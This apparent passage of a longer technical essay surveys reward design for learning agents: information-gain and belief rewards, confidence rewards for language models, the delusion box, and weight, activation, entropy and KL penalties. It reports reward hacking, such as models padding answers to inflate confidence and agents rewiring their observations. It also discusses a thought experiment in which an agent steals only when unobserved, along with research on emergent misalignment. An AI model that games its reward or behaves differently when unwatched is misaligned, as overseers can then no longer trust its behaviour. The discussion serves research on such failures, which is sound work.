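The agent with the coin is surprised by every toss but learns nothing from it. *Information gain* rewards only learning, measured as the reduction in the agent's uncertainty.

Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Tails, which has a probability of 1/4, proves that the coin is fair and removes the whole bit. Heads raises the probability of a two-headed coin to 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.082 bits. The expected gain from the first toss is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.082 = 0.311$ bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, each further toss has 1 bit of surprise but no information gain.

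Without discounting, the gains over many tosses add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. The agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, so it can never gain more than 1 bit in total. The same cancellation stopped the rat from gaining reward by daydreaming about salt. The rat's potential returned to zero at the end, but here it doesn't, so the agent has a lasting reason to finish with more knowledge than it started with.

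The gain is difficult to calculate for a large neural network. Researchers have tried measuring *learning progress*, meaning how much the agent's predictions improve after it sees new data. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do this. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes one, Learning Progress Monitoring, but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. Another approach is to train several world models and reward the agent for visiting places where their predictions disagree. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), a survey, describes this approach as suitable for random environments. Once every model has learned that a coin lands heads half the time, their predictions agree and the reward disappears.

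### A reward function on beliefs

Planning under partial observation has a precise mathematical version of a reward on beliefs. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent keeps a belief $b$ about the hidden state. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\, \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

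Here $T$ is the probability that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in $s'$. The ordinary reward for a belief is the average reward over the states, weighted by the belief, $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$. For example, opening a chest might give a reward of 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. If the agent is 70 percent sure that the chest is full, opening it has an expected reward of 7.

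Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, allow $\rho(b,a)$ to be other functions of the belief as well. One of their examples is negative entropy, which measures how much the agent knows. For $|S|$ possible states it is

$$\rho(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_s b(s) \log_2 b(s)$$

Suppose an object is in one of two rooms, and the agent considers both equally likely. The entropy of its belief is 1 bit, and its reward is 0. If a sensor that is right 90% of the time then indicates that the object is in the left room, the belief becomes 90/10. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits, and the reward rises to 0.531.

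Araya-López and colleagues concentrate on *convex* functions, whose graph curves upward like a bowl. A convex reward gives the agent a reason to look for evidence. With probability 0.82, a second sensor reading will agree with the first and raise the belief to about 0.988, for a reward of 0.905. Otherwise it will contradict the first and return the agent to 50/50, for a reward of 0. The average reward after looking is $0.82 \times 0.905 = 0.742$, up from 0.531 before looking. If the designer rewarded entropy instead, the function would curve downward and looking would lower the average reward from 0.469 to 0.258, so the agent would do better not to look.

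Convexity also makes planning easier. Ordinary POMDP algorithms store the value function as a set of lines or planes and use the highest one at each belief. Araya-López and colleagues prove that a convex reward keeps the value function convex, so these algorithms need few changes. They can approximate a curved reward, such as negative entropy, with tangents, which always lie on or below it. For example, at a belief of 0.8, the tangent drawn at 0.9 gives 0.214, while the true reward is 0.278. Adding more tangents reduces the error.

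A designer can't always replace a reward for information with a reward for what the information is used for. This works for medical diagnosis, where the designer can reward the correct final answer, but surveillance has no final answer, and the people who run the system may decide later what to do with what it finds. An ordinary reward on states and actions also can't capture everything the agent knows. For example, an agent can work out where a hidden object is without seeing it, by searching everywhere else. The designer could include the agent's whole history in the state, but the number of states would then grow very quickly.

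This reward on beliefs is hard to cheat because the agent chooses only what to observe. Bayes' rule then determines the belief, and training can't change that rule, so the direct term is zero. The agent also can't plan to become more confident in the left room in particular, because its next belief in that room, averaged over the two possible readings, is $0.82 \times 0.988 + 0.18 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, which is its current value.

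### Rewarding a language model for confidence

A language model's probabilities for the next token give a measure of how confident it is. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used this confidence as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, scores an answer by its *self-certainty*, the average distance between a uniform distribution $U$ and the model's distribution $p_i$ at each token:

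$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 for probabilities of 50/50, 0.74 bits for 90/10 and 2.33 bits for 99/1. It has no upper limit, whereas negative entropy for two tokens can't exceed 1 bit.

Intuitor generates seven answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared Intuitor with the same algorithm rewarding correct answers. The scores for the model with three billion parameters, in percent, were:

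| Test | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| CRUXEval-O (code reasoning) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |

The model rewarded for confidence did almost as well in mathematics as the one rewarded for correct answers, and better on code, which neither model had trained on. A smaller model improved from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K. But before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of this gain may have come from learning to give a proper answer at all.

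Zhao and colleagues also tested putting self-certainty directly into the loss. The model learned to exploit the measure and its performance collapsed, whereas the policy-gradient version trained reliably. The difference is that the direct term lets the optimiser simply sharpen the model's probabilities, while the behaviour term requires it to reinforce answers that happened to come with high confidence.

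Training failed in a different way when a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence. At about step 100, the model in training began to exploit the reward by adding another problem, already solved, to the end of its answer, which raised the average confidence. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model, updated throughout training, measured the confidence.

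Other researchers reward low entropy in the model's predictions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports better reasoning from this reward and notes that exploration methods usually maximise entropy instead. Deepak Pathak, who introduced the curiosity reward in 2017, co-wrote the paper. Despite the reported improvement, training collapsed when Zhao and colleagues tried an entropy reward for comparison. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that rewarding low entropy works only if the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right.

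The most thorough critical study is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). It covers rewards for confidence and rewards for agreement, in which the model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that all these rewards strengthen the preferences the model started with. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and each round of training triples the odds of the more common one. Its share rises to 82, 93 and then 98 percent. Accuracy rises with it if that answer is correct, but falls from 40 to 2 percent if the other one is.

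In their experiments, performance rose at first and later fell with every method. How soon it fell depended mainly on the model's initial preferences rather than on engineering choices, so no single number of steps is safe for all models. This casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' finding that an updated scorer prevents cheating, since their runs may have ended before the decline. Because the weights are shared, a decline can happen even without the direct term. Reinforcing a confident answer makes its tokens more probable, which makes the model more confident the next time.

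He and colleagues still see uses for these rewards. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse, and the step at which a model collapses indicates how much it would gain from training with correct answers. They also had the model verify answers in tasks where checking is easier than solving. This gave sustained improvement, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Researchers have run into similar problems with programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) lists reward hacking, reduced exploration and model collapse among the failures that earlier studies found when confidence and correctness diverged. EVOL-RL, one remedy in the 2026 survey, selects answers by majority vote but also rewards novelty, using something like curiosity to counteract overconfidence.

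### Changing the belief instead of the world

An agent that earns reward for a belief may be able to change the belief without changing anything else. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it:

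- A reinforcement learner would set its reward signal to the maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, would show itself the observations that count as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which gets reward for predicting its next observation, would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which gets reward for ruling out possible environments, would not keep using the box, because its own made-up observations teach it nothing about the world outside.

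The reinforcement learner may use the box without being certain that it exists. If the learner expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

These are theoretical arguments about agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present them as less rigorous than theorems. Their possible environments are deterministic, so every surprise carries information. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proves that an agent that seeks surprising observations explores its world optimally in the long run, for certain ways of weighting the future. In a random world, though, such an agent could get stuck in front of the television.

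The prediction-seeking agent learns properly from evidence but fails because its reward depends on its observations, which it controls. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating an agent's utility from its model of the environment instead, an approach Bill Hibbard set out in 2012. This requires an accurate model, but the article argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

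The economics paper *Optimal Expectations* (2005), by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, models people who can benefit from a false belief. They enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. The best belief in the model balances these two effects. A language model rewarded only for confidence doesn't face this tradeoff, because it loses no reward when its answer is wrong.

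In the errand example, updating beliefs only on evidence can keep the agent from stealing. Suppose its penalty of 3 for the shopkeeper's loss is multiplied by the probability it assigns to that loss. After a theft it is certain of the loss, so stealing is worth 0 and paying is worth 1, as before. The agent could rig the shop's accounts to show that nothing is missing, but it knows that the rigged accounts would look the same whether or not there was a loss. Under Bayes' rule, its belief and the penalty therefore would not change. If training can adjust the belief directly, lowering the probability to 0.5 is enough to make stealing worth 1.5, so the agent steals.

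## Penalties on weights

When Gleave looked for something in machine learning that resembled Byrnes's proposal, he named two methods, one of which was weight regularisation. The most common form, L2 regularisation, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This can change how a network generalises and how long it can keep learning, but it does not reward or punish any particular thought.

### How the penalty shrinks weights

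Let $L(\theta)$ be the ordinary loss and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ the sum of the squared weights. The penalised loss is

$$L_{\text{pen}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the penalty is $2\lambda\theta$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\nabla L + 2\lambda\theta) = (1 - 2\alpha\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha \nabla L$$

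Each step therefore shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion and then makes the ordinary update, which is why the method is also called weight decay. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the shrinking multiplies each weight by 0.998, so a weight of 5 becomes 4.99. If the ordinary loss never changed that weight, it would fall to about 0.68 after 1,000 steps.

The penalty can be read as an assumption about the weights before training. Suppose each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss $L(\theta)$ is the negative log-probability of the data. The most probable weights given the data then minimise $L(\theta) + \lVert\theta\rVert^2 / (2\sigma^2)$, so $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 corresponds to a variance of 50, so weights more than about 14 from 0 are assumed to be unlikely.

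Most large networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that Adam divides the penalty's slope too. If two weights both equal 1, with a penalty slope of 0.02, but recent gradients were around 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, Adam turns the two slopes into 0.002 and 0.2, and the first weight shrinks a hundred times more slowly. They proposed AdamW, which takes the penalty out of the loss and shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step, and proved that no choice of $\lambda$ makes the two methods equivalent. In image classification, AdamW reduced the test error by 15 percent relative to Adam with the penalty in the loss.

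### Why the penalty has no behaviour term

A designer could subtract the penalty from the return of every episode instead of adding it to the loss. It would then look like a reward that depends on the agent's internals. But in the policy gradient, the penalty's contribution to the behaviour term is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t)\Big] = -\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t)\Big] = 0$$

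The weights are the same in every episode, so the penalty is a constant and factors out of the average. The remaining factor averages to zero, as it did for rewards that came before an action. This leaves only the direct term, $-2\lambda\theta$, which shrinks the weights in the same way as weight decay.

In the errand example, suppose the agent's squared weights add up to 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The penalty then subtracts 1 point from the agent's reward on every errand. The reward for the honest plan falls from 1 to 0, and the reward for the careful plan falls from 2 to 1. With each plan chosen half the time, the gradient towards careful theft is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.25$, the same as without the penalty. The penalty of 3 for forming a theft plan changed this gradient to −0.5 because it applied only to the theft plan.

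An algorithm that kept only the behaviour term would never shrink the weights. In a small batch of episodes, the constant would add some noise to the gradient, and subtracting the average return would remove that noise.

The exception is a constant subtracted at every step instead of once per episode. The total penalty then depends on how long the episode lasts, which the agent's actions affect. In the five-square game with $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of $c$ per step reduces the return for taking the coin to $1 - c$, and the return for walking three steps to the chest to $8.1 - 2.71c$. Once $c$ exceeds about 4.15, the coin is the better choice. Any fixed penalty per step favors the coin in the same way, whether or not it has anything to do with weights. For this reason, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) rescales rewards but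 does not subtract their average, which can change the best policy when episodes vary in length.

### The same behaviour with a different penalty

The size of the weights is also a poor guide to what a network computes. Consider a network with one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$ and passes the result through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The output multiplies this by a second weight $v$:

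$$f(x) = v \cdot \max(0,\, w x)$$

With $w = 2$ and $v = 3$, the output is $6x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. With $w = 1$ and $v = 6$, the output is the same, but the squared weights add up to $1 + 36 = 37$ instead of $4 + 9 = 13$, so the second network's penalty is almost three times as large. Weight decay would push both networks towards $w = v = \sqrt{6}$, where the sum is 12 and the output for positive inputs is still $6x$.

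The hidden unit is active on the same inputs in both networks, so the difference in penalty does not come from which inputs activate it. Its activation is twice as large in the network with the smaller penalty.

Many modern networks have normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, so their weights can change even more freely without changing the outputs. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (Palenicek, Vogt and Peters, 2025) uses a known theorem that multiplying all of a normalised network's weights by a positive number $c$ leaves its outputs the same and divides its gradients by $c$. Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient. Since the weights are also twice as large, a step of plain gradient descent changes them by a quarter as much, relative to their size. Conversely, shrinking the weights makes the network learn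 faster without changing its function.

### What weight penalties do for agents

In 2019 it was still unusual to regularise weights in deep reinforcement learning, because agents were usually trained and tested in the same environment and overfitting did not seem to be a concern. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li et al., 2019) tested six kinds of regularisation with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. L2 regularisation of the policy network clearly improved the final return in 52.8 percent of the combinations of algorithm and task, more than any other method. The figure was 66.7 percent on the harder tasks and 25 percent on the easier ones. When its strength was well chosen, L2 regularisation never clearly reduced the return.

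The effect could be large. On one humanoid task, an agent trained with the algorithm PPO averaged a return of 3,485 without regularisation and 8,148 with the L2 penalty. The penalty also reduced the norm of its policy weights (the square root of the summed squares) from 30.73 to 8.71. A bonus for more random action choices raised the return only to 3,805. Liu and colleagues suggest that even in a single environment an agent has to generalise from situations it has met to those it has not, and that small weights help it do so. Regularising only the network that estimates values helped far less often. Liu and colleagues also found that AdamW performed slightly worse than Adam with the penalty in the loss, the reverse of the result in image classification.

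More recent work mostly concerns *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning. An agent's data changes as its policy improves, so it has to keep learning throughout training. Weights tend to grow during training, which slows learning in a normalised network. *SingularClip* (2026) lists weight decay as one of several remedies for this slowdown.

Palenicek and colleagues found that the weights of the value network in CrossQ, an algorithm for continuous control, grew considerably faster with five updates per environment step than with one, and training became unreliable on some tasks. They rescaled two layers' weights to a size of 1 after every update and kept ordinary weight decay for the output layer. On 25 simulated control tasks, the modified algorithm trained stably at five updates per step. It was competitive with a leading method that made ten updates per step and periodically reset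 its network.

Lee and colleagues removed weight decay from their agent, SimbaV2, and instead kept nearly all its weights at a fixed size. SimbaV2 averaged 0.892 on 57 control tasks, compared with 0.780 for a predecessor that used weight decay. Only part of this gain can come from the change to the weights, because the score fell to about 0.85 when the researchers undid either of two other changes, one to the value loss and one to the scaling of rewards. But a version with those two changes and without the normalisation did not benefit from more updates per step.

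These methods do not always help. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), an L2 penalty of 0.001 reduced the agent's success rate. The paper suggests that weight decay hinders training when new data arrives continuously and overfitting is not the main problem. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but in the noisiest and most difficult settings, training failed mainly because the value estimates became unstable.

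In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The usual setting is 0.1, but among models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, those with a setting of 1.0 did best on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter predicted text best with 0.1 but learned the reasoning tasks best with 0.3. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the study doesn't show that the same settings are best before reinforcement learning.

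In all these experiments, the penalty changed how well or how long a network learned. The researchers did not use it to encourage one line of thought over another, and they could not have specified a line of thought with a sum of squared weights.

### Whether a preference for simplicity could make an agent honest

A weight penalty might still influence an agent's motives indirectly. "Follow the rules" is shorter than "follow the rules unless unobserved". If the exception requires larger weights, weight decay would favour the honest rule, and the designer would not need a detector for dishonest thoughts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general hope, that human feedback is accurate enough for the intended behaviour to be the simplest explanation of that feedback. The paper cites experiments in which networks learned simpler functions first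 and strong models corrected some of their weaker teachers' mistakes.

Byrnes considered this objection to his argument about scheming and was not persuaded. Reinforcement learning can already produce rules with exceptions when the exceptions help to predict reward. He gives the example of MuZero, which can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He accepts that a prior preference for simplicity could break a tie if the agent had no evidence either way. But in his scenario the agent has broken rules unnoticed and been rewarded for it, so the evidence favours the exception.

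The errand example suggests that this is slightly too strong. The careful plan is worth $2(1-w)$ more than the honest one when somebody is watching a fraction $w$ of the time. Suppose the exception adds $\Delta$ to the sum of squared weights. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the honest rule has the better penalised return if

$$0.01\,\Delta > 2(1 - w)$$

If somebody is watching half the time, $\Delta$ has to exceed 100, compared with 20 at 90 percent and only 2 at 99 percent. A preference for small weights can therefore outweigh a real difference in reward if oversight has made that difference small.

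This may not help much in practice. An agent that runs errands has other reasons to notice who is in the shop, so the exception could reuse weights the agent already has and add little to the sum. Raising $\lambda$ would penalize the exception more, but also everything else the agent has learned. If the penalty is read as a Gaussian prior, the prior counts once while every errand adds evidence, so with enough errands any advantage of the exception, however small, would outweigh the prior. The inequality above instead assumes that the designer keeps $\lambda$ fixed relative to the average return.

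The best experimental support for the simplicity argument comes from fine-tuning on harmful data. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and harmful or hostile answers to about 40 percent of general questions. To limit the harmful behaviour to medicine, the researchers had to penalise the model for changing its answers on other subjects. It then gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

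They compared the general solution with the narrow one, which adds an exception to the same rule. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical examples with smaller weights. It also lost less performance when they added noise to the weights. When they removed the extra penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

One result from this work counts against the idea that priors only break ties. The researchers mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, which should have taught the model to give bad advice only on medical questions. It still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with less bad advice it learned neither the narrow rule nor the broad one well. A commenter suggested that a model following the narrow rule has to judge whether each question is medical, and any doubt makes it less confident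 in the answer it is trained to give. The careful thief has a similar problem in judging whether anyone is watching.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning of small additions to a model, not reinforcement learning. Soligo (2025), in a talk on the same findings, warned that the measures of size and stability lack a strong theoretical basis and that the team had not tested whether they predict how models generalise. A shortage of parameters may not be the only cause of the preference for the broad rule. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* found significant broad misalignment even with large additions, though its results were noisy.

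It is also unclear how closely small weights correspond to simple rules. The usual evidence for a link is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises the answers to arithmetic problems and much later learns a general method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay causes this change because the general method can reach the same loss with smaller weights, but acknowledges that grokking also occurs without weight decay. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay learned general solutions while their weights kept growing.

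Even a strong preference for simplicity does not necessarily favour honesty. In the medical experiment, the simpler rule was the worse one. Harris and colleagues warn that flawed feedback can lead a model to reduce its loss through a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user. They trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. The model received a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing with it. If the rewards for agreeing were spread evenly over that range, always agreeing earned the same average reward as checking the sum, and was simpler. The model's rate of wrongly agreeing was 47.4 percent before this training and 47.9 percent after it. Because the model already agreed too often before training, the experiment cannot separate a preference for simplicity from the model's earlier habits.

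A more direct test would train agents in a setting like the shop, where theft earns slightly more reward than honesty if nobody is watching. The experimenters would vary how often the agents were watched and the strength of the weight penalty, then offer each agent new kinds of unwatched opportunities to steal. They would also have to check that the agents could still tell when somebody was watching, because a strong penalty might make an agent honest only by making it less perceptive. Byrnes would expect perceptive agents that had often profited from unwatched theft in training to steal again. It would count against him if they turned down the new opportunities, and did so more often under a stronger penalty. If honesty appeared only in agents that had never stolen unobserved, the penalty would have been breaking a tie, as he says.

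## Penalties on activations, in the loss and in the reward

Gleave's other candidate, a penalty on activations, is closer to Byrnes's proposal than weight decay is, because activations change with the input. The penalty can therefore be larger for one of the errand-running agent's plans than for another. But it depends on how large the activations are, not on what they represent.

### Charging for size

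The two common forms are the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations, and the L2 penalty, which adds up their squares:

$$L_{\text{L1}} = L + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i |h_i(x)|\Big], \qquad L_{\text{L2}} = L + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i h_i(x)^2\Big]$$

$h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and the average runs over the training inputs. The slope of the L1 penalty stays the same as an activation shrinks, so the optimiser keeps reducing the activation until it reaches zero. The slope of the L2 penalty is $2\lambda h$, which shrinks with the activation. L1 therefore tends to leave a few active units, while L2 tends to leave many weakly active ones. If a single unit with an activation of 4 represents a plan, the penalty is $4\lambda$ under L1 and $16\lambda$ under L2. If four units with activations of 1 represent the same plan, the penalty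 is $4\lambda$ under both.

A network can also make its activations smaller without changing what it computes. In the two-weight network $f(x) = v \cdot \max(0, wx)$, weights of $w = 2$ and $v = 3$ turn an input of 1 into a hidden activation of 2 and an output of 6. With $w = 0.02$ and $v = 300$, the hidden activation is 0.02 and the output is still 6. The L1 penalty falls by a factor of 100 with no change in behaviour. An activation penalty therefore needs some limit on the weights to have much effect. Weight decay would prevent this rescaling because it penalises squared weights, and $300^2$ is 90,000.

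In the theft example, suppose the designer subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward for every plan it forms. The honest plan is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and the careful theft plan 1.8 instead of 2, so the agent still prefers to steal. If the penalty is instead 0.2 per unit of activity, the careful theft plan may lose more reward than the honest one, because the agent has to look around the shop and remember what it saw. The agent would prefer the honest plan only if the theft plan took more than five extra units of activity. The designer could raise the penalty until the agent preferred honesty, but a high penalty would also discourage an honest agent from comparing two brands of flour or counting its change.

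### Activity as an energy cost

Neural activity uses energy. The review *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) puts the human brain's consumption at about 20 watts and argues that this limited supply favours low firing rates and codes that mainly represent surprising inputs.

Researchers have imitated this pressure by penalising activity in artificial networks. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) describes an experiment by Ali and colleagues with a recurrent network, which feeds its activity at one step into the next. They trained it to minimise the absolute value of each unit's total input, before the ReLU. The network developed signs of *predictive coding*, in which a system compares incoming signals with its predictions. Units that received visual input seemed to inhibit themselves selectively, and other units seemed to predict upcoming input.

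This lowers the penalty because the predictable part of the input is cancelled. If a unit receives an input of 5 at every step and the rest of the network learns to send it −5, its total is 0. When the input unexpectedly rises to 7, the total is 2, and the network is penalized only for that unpredicted difference.

A penalty on the size of activations can therefore change what units represent, but the designer doesn't choose what that will be. The penalty is smaller for whatever the network can predict, so a practised thief would be penalized less than a nervous beginner. The survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) also reports that researchers still debate whether predictive coding saves energy.

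### Two rooms

Ali and colleagues' network could only change how it processed its inputs. An agent can also change which inputs it receives, and whether it does so depends on where the designer puts the penalty, in the loss or in the reward.

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. Room A gives a reward of 4 and the network uses 5 units of activity there, while room B gives a reward of 3 and the network uses 1 unit. The penalty is 0.5 per unit of activity. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward, A is worth $4 - 2.5 = 1.5$ and B is worth $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$, so the agent learns to choose B. If the penalty is only in the loss, the rewards remain 4 and 3, so the agent chooses A. The optimiser then reduces the network's activity in A as far as it can without losing the reward of 4.

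These are the behaviour term and the direct term of the policy gradient. If the agent starts by choosing each room half the time, and a parameter $u$ raises the probability of A through the logistic function, the gradients are:

| Where the charge acts | Push towards room A ($u$) | Push on activity in room A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −0.25 | 0 |
| Loss only | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | −0.25 | −0.25 |

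With both terms, the agent moves towards B while the optimiser is still reducing A's activity. If B continues to need 1 unit, A becomes the better room once its activity falls below 3, because at 3 units its reward after the penalty is $4 - 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$, the same as B's. But the push on A's activity is proportional to how often the agent goes there. Once the agent visits A only one time in a hundred, the push falls from 0.25 to 0.005, and the agent may settle on B before A's activity drops below 3.

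### Randomness as a bonus

Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robot control, also has a term that can go in the loss or in the reward. The term is a bonus, $\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, that encourages the agent to act randomly, where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of its policy and $\alpha$ is a weight. The standard version adds the bonus to the objective when it updates the policy, which makes the agent's choice in the current state more random. It also adds the bonus to the reward when it estimates values, so the agent learns to seek out states where it can act randomly later.

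Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, tested whether the second use helps. In their simplest task, the agent starts at the left end of a row of five squares and loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. A fully random policy has an entropy of about 0.7, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ it earns a bonus of 0.14 per step. Its net reward is then $0.14 - 0.05 = 0.09$ points per step, so the agent does better by never finishing. With $\alpha$ fixed, standard soft actor-critic made almost no progress. A version that kept the entropy bonus in the policy update but removed it from the reward learned the task well.

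A two-legged robot also learned to prolong its episodes. It earned points for walking forward and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million training steps, it began doing the splits, which let it stay upright and collect the entropy bonus without walking forward. Soft actor-critic gradually lowers $\alpha$, so the bonus soon became very small, but the robot was still struggling to improve after two million training steps.

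This is partly the episode-length problem that comes with any constant reward per step. Yu and colleagues also tried subtracting the average bonus. That fixed the problem in the row of squares, but on some other tasks the agent still did worse than with no entropy reward. The bonus varies from state to state, so it can distract the agent from the task even when its average is zero.

Across 26 control tasks, removing the entropy reward usually made little difference or improved performance. On four standard locomotion tasks, the learning curves with and without the reward were very close, while on three of eight tasks from another collection the version without it did much better. That version also coped slightly better when the researchers put an unfamiliar obstacle in the agent's path. The results cover continuous control, and the researchers do not claim that entropy rewards are useless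 in general. The results show that a bonus can affect behaviour very differently depending on whether it counts towards future return.

### Staying close to the original model

When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. They use it to try to stop the model from losing its command of language or exploiting flaws in the reward. Like an activation penalty, it depends on quantities the network computes for each input.

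Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analysed what happens when designers put this penalty in the reward or in the loss. Calculating the exact divergence over all possible texts is infeasible, so training algorithms estimate it from the texts that the model writes. The simplest estimate, K1, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a token. Another, K3, is usually less noisy:

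$$\text{K1} = -\log r, \qquad \text{K3} = r - 1 - \log r, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

Both give the correct divergence on average, but their gradients can be wrong. Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the trained model says "yes" with probability 0.8. A correct penalty should push that probability back towards 0.5. If a parameter $u$ controls it through the logistic function, the size of the push for each arrangement, before multiplying by the penalty's weight, is:

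| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K3 | −0.078 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

The correct value is 0.222. K1 in the loss gives zero because its slope is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero over the possible answers. The whole effect of K1 therefore comes from the behaviour term. With K3 in the reward, the penalty is 0.095 for "yes" and 0.584 for "no", so training makes "no" even rarer and moves the model further from the reference. Using either estimate in both the loss and the reward gives the correct value. Shah and colleagues show that this holds in general when the model learns from texts it has just written.

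The experiments used two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength tested. K1 in the loss should have had no effect on average, but its noise made training unstable in several runs. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. At the weakest penalty, its relative advantage with the Qwen model averaged 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on science questions outside the model's training. With the Llama model, the advantage was 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because K3 in the loss also minimises a different divergence, token by token. Still, many implementations of GRPO, a popular training algorithm for language models,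 use K3 in the loss.

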